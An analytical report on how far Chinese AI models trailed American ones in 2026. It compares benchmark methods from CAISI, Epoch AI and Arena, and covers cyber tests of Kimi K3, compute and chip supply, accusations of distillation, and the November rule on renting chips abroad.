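Censorship, crackdowns and police contracts matter to forecasters mainly if they change how good Chinese models are. In 2026, published estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models ranged from about 3% to about eight months, mostly because they measured different things. Some are based on test scores, some on which model's answers people prefer, and others on how many months China takes to match an American model.

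### The trouble with percentages

News reports usually give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and 10–15% on average over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

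A percentage like this depends heavily on how hard the test is, so accurate reports can give very different gaps. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several tests in April 2026. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, so V4 Pro's score was 6% lower. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so V4 Pro's score was 44% lower. On a university mathematics contest, both scored 96%.

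Easy tests make models look closer in ability than they are, because no model can score above 100%. Developers therefore keep replacing tests, which makes scores hard to compare from one year to the next.

### What a vote on Arena measures

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". Its main evidence was an American lead of 2.7% on Arena, a website where people ask a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

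But an Arena rating has no true zero, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful. With the same votes, the lead would be 1.6% if Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating and 8.4% if it subtracted 1,000.

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so the difference in points gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

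We would therefore expect people to prefer Claude's answer to ByteDance's about 56% of the time. This modest lead would not change if Arena raised or lowered every score by the same amount.

Votes are also a weak guide to how well models do difficult work. Both models can give good answers to many of the questions people ask a chatbot. A model that can finish a long programming job gets no extra votes from someone who wants a poem. Arena probably gives a fair picture of how pleasant models are to use, but understates the gap in the abilities that matter most for forecasts.

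### How CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind

CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. If one student answers eight easy questions correctly and another answers six very hard ones, a simple count ranks the first student higher. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, so it may rank the second student higher.

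CAISI ran the models on the same tasks, with the same software and the same limits on how much text they could process, and marked each answer right or wrong. It then assumed that model *i* solves task *j* with this probability:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each test within a field.

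The resulting abilities are hard to interpret, so CAISI converted them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so:

ratio of odds = 10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

| Chance that V4 Pro solves a task | Its odds | GPT-5.5's odds | Chance that GPT-5.5 solves it |
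|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

The gap matters most on tasks that V4 Pro usually fails. If V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, a user may hardly notice the difference, but GPT-5.5 can do many jobs that V4 Pro rarely finishes. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

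The ratio of 14 applies to the odds of success on a single task, and the ratio calculated from whole-test scores is usually smaller. If half of a test's tasks were trivial and half almost impossible, both models would score about 50%, however different their abilities. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about 4.5 times V4 Pro's.

To convert points into months, CAISI plotted the scores of each country's best models against their release dates and fitted a line through each group. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. That lag was typical, since the American line tended to be roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

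DeepSeek's own results implied a much shorter lag. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's scale, however, Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means its odds of solving any given task were about three times V4 Pro's.

### How Epoch AI counts the months

Epoch AI calculated its average lag of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025 differently. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model then available and found the last date when the best American model was no better. That day's lag was the number of days since that date, and Epoch AI averaged the lags across the whole period. It counted two models as equal if their scores on its index were within one point.

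Under this method, the lag grows by a day every day until China releases a better model, then drops suddenly. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. A forecaster who checks just after a big Chinese release will therefore see a much smaller lag than one who checks just before it.

The index itself resembles CAISI's scale, but Epoch AI works with a model's overall score on each test instead of its answer to each question:

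expected score = σ(α × (model's ability − test's difficulty))

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that CAISI used. The extra number, α, describes how sharply scores on a test rise with ability, and it is low for a test that mixes easy and hard questions. In the data behind the index, GPT-5 was about 11 points ahead of the small model GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 scored 87% on a mathematics contest, and GPT-5 nano scored 74%. On FrontierMath, a much harder test, they scored 25% and 7%.

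Epoch AI's later estimate covers January to May 2026 and compares open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight, so the estimate is a reasonable guide to China. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months and scored eight points lower, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month lag depends on a generous rule. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or eight months, and six seems the most reasonable.

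Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 when it came out on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range for K2.6's score, 148 to 159, includes the scores of almost every leading American model of the previous year.

### The split verdict on Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was the best argument that China had almost caught up. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

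A week later, two government testing bodies, America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), published much less flattering results in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and measured how far they could get in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target's computer. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

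The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, but K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

K3's one success in July came only about three months after a model first completed The Last Ones. That model was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). But American models had improved so quickly since April that K3 was far less reliable than the best of them, which succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

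The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, which normally block some dangerous requests. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting the attacks. For a hacker with ordinary access, the gap in how much help the two countries' models give may therefore be smaller than the gap in their capabilities.

Chinese models have for some time been further behind on some tasks than on others. In late 2025, NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking was half a percentage point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but 33.5 points behind on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Scores on knowledge tests are close to the maximum, which leaves less room for a gap than on hacking tests and explains part of the contrast. K2 Thinking also trailed the older Claude Opus 4 on the hacking tests, so some of its weakness there was probably real.

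### Gaming the tests

Public test scores become a less reliable measure of a model's ability when developers try to raise them. The crudest way is to train the model on the test's own questions, which sometimes happens by accident because copies are all over the internet. Developers can also train on many similar problems, or report only the tests on which their model did well.

American companies have faced the same accusations. According to Stanford HAI, critics in 2025 accused Meta of using special versions of Llama 4 to climb the leaderboards and perhaps of training on test questions, which Meta disputed. Stanford HAI also notes that OpenAI's o3 scored lower on one test than OpenAI had first implied. Singh and colleagues, in a study Stanford HAI summarises, argue that Arena let some companies test several variants of a model privately before choosing one to show. Training on extra conversations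 from Arena also improved a model's results there.

Many public tests also contain bad questions. Stanford HAI reports error rates of 2% to 42% on nine widely used tests. But its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which suggests that they cover only the 50 most suspicious questions in each test and that the error rate for a whole test is lower. Bad questions make models look closer together, because even a perfect model loses marks when the answer key is wrong.

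The usual remedy is a held-out benchmark, a test whose questions developers have not seen. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models, perhaps because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. For this reason, it thinks it may be underestimating the lag.

CAISI's results for V4 Pro seem to fit that explanation at first. Two of its tests measured software engineering. On the public one, SWE-Bench Verified, V4 Pro was seven points behind GPT-5.5, and on the private one, PortBench, it was 34 points behind. But CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of about the same overall ability:

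| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 90% | 97% |

GPT-5.4 mini's score falls as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's between the public software test, SWE-Bench, and the private one, PortBench. If gaming explained the drop, DeepSeek and OpenAI would have to have gamed SWE-Bench to almost exactly the same degree, which seems unlikely. The simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from weaker ones. V4 Pro's results look unusually good only in mathematics contests, where it scored three to seven points higher than GPT-5.4 mini on all three tests.

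DeepSeek's scores were also genuine, at least where CAISI checked. CAISI reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond result before running its own tests. DeepSeek could claim to be only two months behind mainly because of which tests it reported. Moonshot has even understated a result. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the company reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding and other computer work, and Artificial Analysis later measured 67.2%.

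### Can outsiders trust CAISI's private tests?

CAISI built PortBench itself and had not published a full description of it when it released the V4 Pro results. This secrecy protected the test from gaming, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether the tasks were fair or happened to suit American models.

CAISI also answers to a political appointee, the commerce secretary, who had used its earlier DeepSeek results to promote American AI. Its officials would have found it awkward to report that China had caught up.

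CAISI's weighting also affects the result. It counts each field equally, so a test that is the only one in its field has a lot of influence. If the nine tests that CAISI ran on V4 Pro had been the whole calculation, the only hacking test and the only abstract-reasoning test would each have counted for 20%, and each mathematics contest for less than 7%. V4 Pro did badly on the first two and very well on the contests, so a tester who gave mathematics more weight than hacking would have found a shorter lag. CAISI also had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

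Private tests may also be less private for some models than for others. CAISI ran V4 Pro on machines it controlled, so DeepSeek could not see the questions. Closed American models normally run on their developers' computers, so the developers could in principle record the questions. There is no evidence that any company has used such records to improve its scores, but doing so would favour the American models.

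Several facts count in CAISI's favour. It fixed its list of tests before seeing the results. Only two of the nine tests were private, and V4 Pro was also far behind on the hacking test, which CAISI built from public challenges. CAISI also published findings favourable to DeepSeek, such as that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, used a stricter rule and found a lag of six months. The two-month difference gives a rough idea of how much CAISI's choice of tests and methods could have added to its estimate.

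### Since September 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its index twice in the autumn, mostly to make it harder to game. In September, it dropped GPQA-Diamond because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling, and added a private test of office work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, launched on 27 October, raised the weight of private questions or answers from 45% to 60%, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？*, 2026). Four complex tasks in which models work on their own now make up 55% of the score.

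The new version suddenly made China look much further behind. According to 박, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points below the best American model on 26 October. Under version 5, the gap between the two countries' best models started at 12 points, although no model had become better or worse. On the new test of independent research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

The extra nine points may reflect Chinese labs gaming their scores, or a real weakness at long tasks that the old index hardly tested. Version 5 also made the tasks longer and gave more weight to coding and science. A lab that had gamed its scores would be worse than people thought at everything, while a lab that was weak at long tasks could fix that with more training of the right kind.

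The gap then widened again without any change to the index. By 8 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had made all of the top ten models. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47. In little more than a month, the best American score had risen by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap to 18 points.

A growing gap in points does not have to mean a longer lag in months. If the lag stays the same:

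gap in points = lag in months × American progress in points per month

If China stays six months behind and the American frontier moves by two points a month, the gap is 12 points. If the frontier speeds up to three points a month, the gap grows to 18 points even though the lag is unchanged. The real figures would fit this pattern, but they would also fit a lag that had started to grow. The date when a Chinese model reaches 58 on version 5, the best American score in late October, will help distinguish the two. If that happens by the end of April 2027, the lag will have been about six months.

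Measurements in months have not yet shown the lag growing, at least in cybersecurity. AISI estimated in the summer that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded on 8 December that this gap had broadly held. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, was about as good as Mythos 5, released in June, at attacking three new simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, found a somewhat longer lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

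The frontier has already advanced, however. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, in every run they completed. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could solve it.

Chinese models have also lost some of their price advantage. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the new index at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many more tokens to finish a task.

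| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American trend, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
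| AISI, summer 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking | About 4 months |

These estimates share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent studies would be. They suggest that the best Chinese models were about six months behind in 2026, and probably between four and eight. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag to nine months.

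Some American companies also trail the frontier. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a new index of progress. Amazon has plenty of money and chips and does not answer to the Communist Party, so a lag of that size is not by itself evidence that an authoritarian government is holding its companies back.

### Models that the public can't use

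All these estimates cover only the released frontier. Epoch AI's database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, as unreleased in May 2026. If American labs hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the lag between what the two countries have actually built is longer than the published figures:

lag in models built = lag in models released + American delay − Chinese delay

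If Chinese models are released six months after comparable American ones, and American labs wait three months before releasing a model while Chinese labs wait one, then Chinese labs are eight months behind in building them. The three-month and one-month delays are guesses, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. American delays are probably longer, since a leader loses less by waiting and a follower needs the publicity. The White House framework that gives the US government access to top models before release could add up to 30 days to the American delay.

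Chinese labs also have unreleased models, and chatbots for the Chinese public need official approval first, so the release delays on the two sides could partly cancel out. Adding roughly one to three months to the gap seems sensible, which would put China about seven to nine months behind in the models that labs have built.

The six-month figure is the right one for predicting competition between products, because companies that buy AI can use only released models. The longer figure, which includes the allowance, is more relevant to a race to automate AI research, because a lab can use a model to help develop the next one for months before outsiders can test the first.

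## How do computing power and copying affect the gap?

Six months is a short lag for companies with so few chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Chinese labs have partly made up for this by using their chips efficiently and learning from American models. The US government is now trying to restrict both their access to chips and their copying of American models.

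### What labs do with their chips

A lab needs compute for experiments, for the final training run of each model and for serving customers. Epoch AI finds that labs spend more on experiments than on final training runs. An idea that improves a small model may not help a large one, so engineers have to test it at several sizes before using it in an expensive run. A lab with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas, or test the same ideas on much larger models.

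Serving customers also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half for research and half to serve its billion or so users. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

### How many chips does China have?

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

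For *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China. The first method started from American indictments and news reports about chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted for undetected cases, and gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, and gave about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calls that roughly a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone had.

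In the ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analyst estimated the total from how much compute Chinese companies seem to need and got about 2.8 million. A colleague who counted the supply got almost the same figure. The two did not compare figures until they had finished, but they may both be wrong.

Rented chips are the hardest to count, because cloud companies don't publish the figures. The South China Morning Post reported in October that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026.

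| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute added since 2022 | About 10% | 72% |
| AI chips made in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) |
| One of the largest AI data centres, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 (Huawei, Horinger) | About 1.2 million (SpaceX, Colossus 2) |
| Capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts |

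The shares in the first row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include Chinese-made chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the size of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) is the source for the last row. China has nearly half as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about a seventh as much AI compute, so its shortage of chips is much greater than its shortage of data centres.

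### Huawei's limits

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips, each able on paper to do about seven times as much calculation as one of Huawei's. Huawei's chips would therefore have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Google, another American supplier, added 2 million H100-equivalents of its own chips in the third quarter alone (Epoch AI's *AI chips*), more than twice the computing power Huawei will make all year.

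The immediate problem is that Chinese factories make very little high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, and about a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it also smuggled ten times as much memory as China makes, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

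By 2028 memory should be less scarce, and China's weaker processors will matter more. American rules keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's can. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

Huawei does better on price. If its best 2026 chip costs about $20,000, half the price of a comparable Nvidia chip, a dollar spent on Huawei buys about a third as much calculation as a dollar spent on Nvidia, but the same memory speed. Memory speed often matters more for running a finished model than for training one. This may partly explain why DeepSeek still used Huawei chips to run its model after failing to train on them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips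 have started to run popular models and to train some.

### Inventing and reproducing

A lab with a tenth of the compute can try to invent better methods, reproduce its rivals' methods, or train on its rivals' models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one:

effective gap = compute gap × (richer lab's efficiency ÷ poorer lab's efficiency)

If a new method doubles the efficiency of both labs, a tenfold gap is still tenfold.

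Scarce compute gives a poorer lab some advantages in inventing new methods. It has a strong reason to save compute, and it loses less money if an odd idea fails in a small training run. DeepSeek, for example, invented a widely used way of saving memory. But a lab needs experiments to learn which ideas work, and some of the best ideas help most at the largest scale. The transformer, scaling laws (formulas that predict how much better a model gets with more compute) and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. American labs also pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI concludes that richer labs probably have the advantage in invention.

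Reproducing a result is easier than achieving it first, because a lab that knows something is possible can put its effort into finding out how. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than any earlier program. Within seven months, academics who knew only the outline of its design had built RoseTTAFold with roughly half the compute. It scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of o1's compute, although its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

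Copying a rival's method still takes time. Even if a lab understood a new method on the day a rival released it, a new training run might take three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy other labs' results. American labs can copy too, and may even gain more from published work because Chinese labs publish more of their methods.

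### What a few billion words can teach

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the only shortcut that clearly helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from except its own.

Copying a model's skills takes surprisingly little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to pass R1's skills on to smaller models. On a hard science test, R1 scored 72%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 34%. On an easier mathematics test, the three scored 97%, 94% and 84%. Small models evidently learn narrow skills well but miss much of the broader ability.

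Epoch AI has weak evidence on how much computing power distillation saves in total. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but other improvements could explain some of that. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. A follower still has to train its model by trial and error, which needs chips, and a leader can keep its best model to itself.

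A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If ability depended only on compute, the lag would be the time since the leader had as much as the follower has now:

lag in years = log(effective gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in the leader's compute)

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute means a lag of about 20 months. If distillation and other savings let the follower get three times as much out of its chips, the lag falls to ten months, and if they let it get five times as much, the lag falls to six. Better training methods, which this calculation ignores, would shorten all three lags. Still, a lag of about six months looks like what one would expect from a lab that is short of chips but uses them efficiently.

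### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting answers from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly bought access from resellers, one of whom ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The table converts Anthropic's counts of exchanges into tokens using 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested.

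| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distil R1, so it can't explain much of the company's success. DeepSeek may have wanted the data for a narrower purpose. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, write out reasoning step by step, and produce harmless replacements for questions about dissidents and Party leaders. If so, Claude helped DeepSeek train a model to avoid politics. MiniMax's total is more than 30 times what DeepSeek used for R1, and Lambert thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model.

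Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and payment patterns, and says some of Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. The case against MiniMax is the most convincing because, when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic competes with these labs and has long supported export controls, and its post describes the records without including them. Fortune (2026) also noted that it is hard to distinguish theft from standard practice, since labs everywhere distil their own models.

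The White House followed in April with a memo accusing Chinese organisations of industrial-scale distillation. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai called the memo a new round of technology controls. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired banned Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he was considering sanctions. Moonshot had not replied when Park (2026) described the claims in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, four days before the company was due to publish K3's weights.

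Kratsios's posts included no evidence that would let outsiders check the claim about Fable. The timing also limits how much Fable could have contributed. Anthropic withdrew it from 12 June to 1 July, and K3 came out in mid-July, so Moonshot would have had to collect most of Fable's answers before 12 June or rush them into a nearly finished model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's test results support the accusation of distillation. K3 was close to the American models on general tests but far behind at hacking, where Anthropic's safeguards block the most useful answers. But GLM-5.2 did even worse at hacking, and Moonshot's older K2 Thinking had the same weakness before Fable came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro then roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on new hacking tests, although the same safeguards should have kept those answers from Moonshot. Some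 distillation seems very likely, but how much of K3's ability came from it is unknown.

The Trump administration has not condemned distillation in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended legitimate uses of distillation and the open-weight models that depend on it.

### The rule of 19 November

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asian data centres, and in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Many such contracts run for five to seven years.

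The new rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Tencent's order in Japan was at least 20 times that. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid it by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings.

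Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January, so the details could change. The rule's effect also depends on how many licences officials grant.

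Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas compute. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. One source blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on American labs' better defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push its launch into 2027.

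These are anonymous accounts, and Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate the harm while Washington is taking comments. A longer interval between releases also adds less to the lag than it might seem. If a company's models are always equally far behind on the day they come out:

average lag = lag on release day + half the interval between releases

If a company is four months behind on the day it releases a model, releasing every twelve months instead of every six raises its average gap from seven months to ten. Other Chinese companies release models in between, which would normally reduce the effect on the country's gap. But the rule affects all the companies that rent chips abroad, so they may slow down at the same time.

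### Do controls hold China back or build up Huawei?

Supporters of export controls cite the gap in chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. It also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated, because by Epoch AI's estimates a hundredfold increase would at least match Nvidia. But such growth is unlikely within a year or two, and the article's case for export controls doesn't depend on this claim.

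Critics reply that shortages make Chinese companies adapt. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes how these companies have found ways to serve more users with each chip, and how China pushed out Google in the 2010s partly to help its own internet companies. Export controls now give Huawei a similar protected market, and in the past year it overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China. Some also claim that Chinese firms can already train large models without foreign chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

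Controls probably do increase demand for Huawei's chips, as critics argue. But Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, because other American rules restrict the machines and memory it needs to make more. Its software is also unreliable and poorly documented, which is why Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Controls therefore look likely to widen the gap until about 2030. If China then learns to make its own advanced chip-printing machines, its push towards self-sufficiency could work, and Washington would have lost its main means of slowing Chinese AI.

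### AI that does AI research

Compute could matter much more once AI models do a large part of AI research. A lab could then do more research by running more copies of its best model, and a lab with ten times the chips could run about ten times as many copies. It could also use stronger models than anyone else's, including unreleased ones that rivals can't distil. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the speed-up in research from using AI was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

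Suppose that American labs start with a six-month lead, and AI then speeds up their research by 50% and Chinese research by 20%. After a year, the American labs have made progress that would have taken 18 months at the old speed, and the Chinese labs 14.4 months. The gap has grown from 6 months of old-speed progress to 9.6. But American labs now make that much progress in 6.4 months, so the lag in calendar time has hardly changed.

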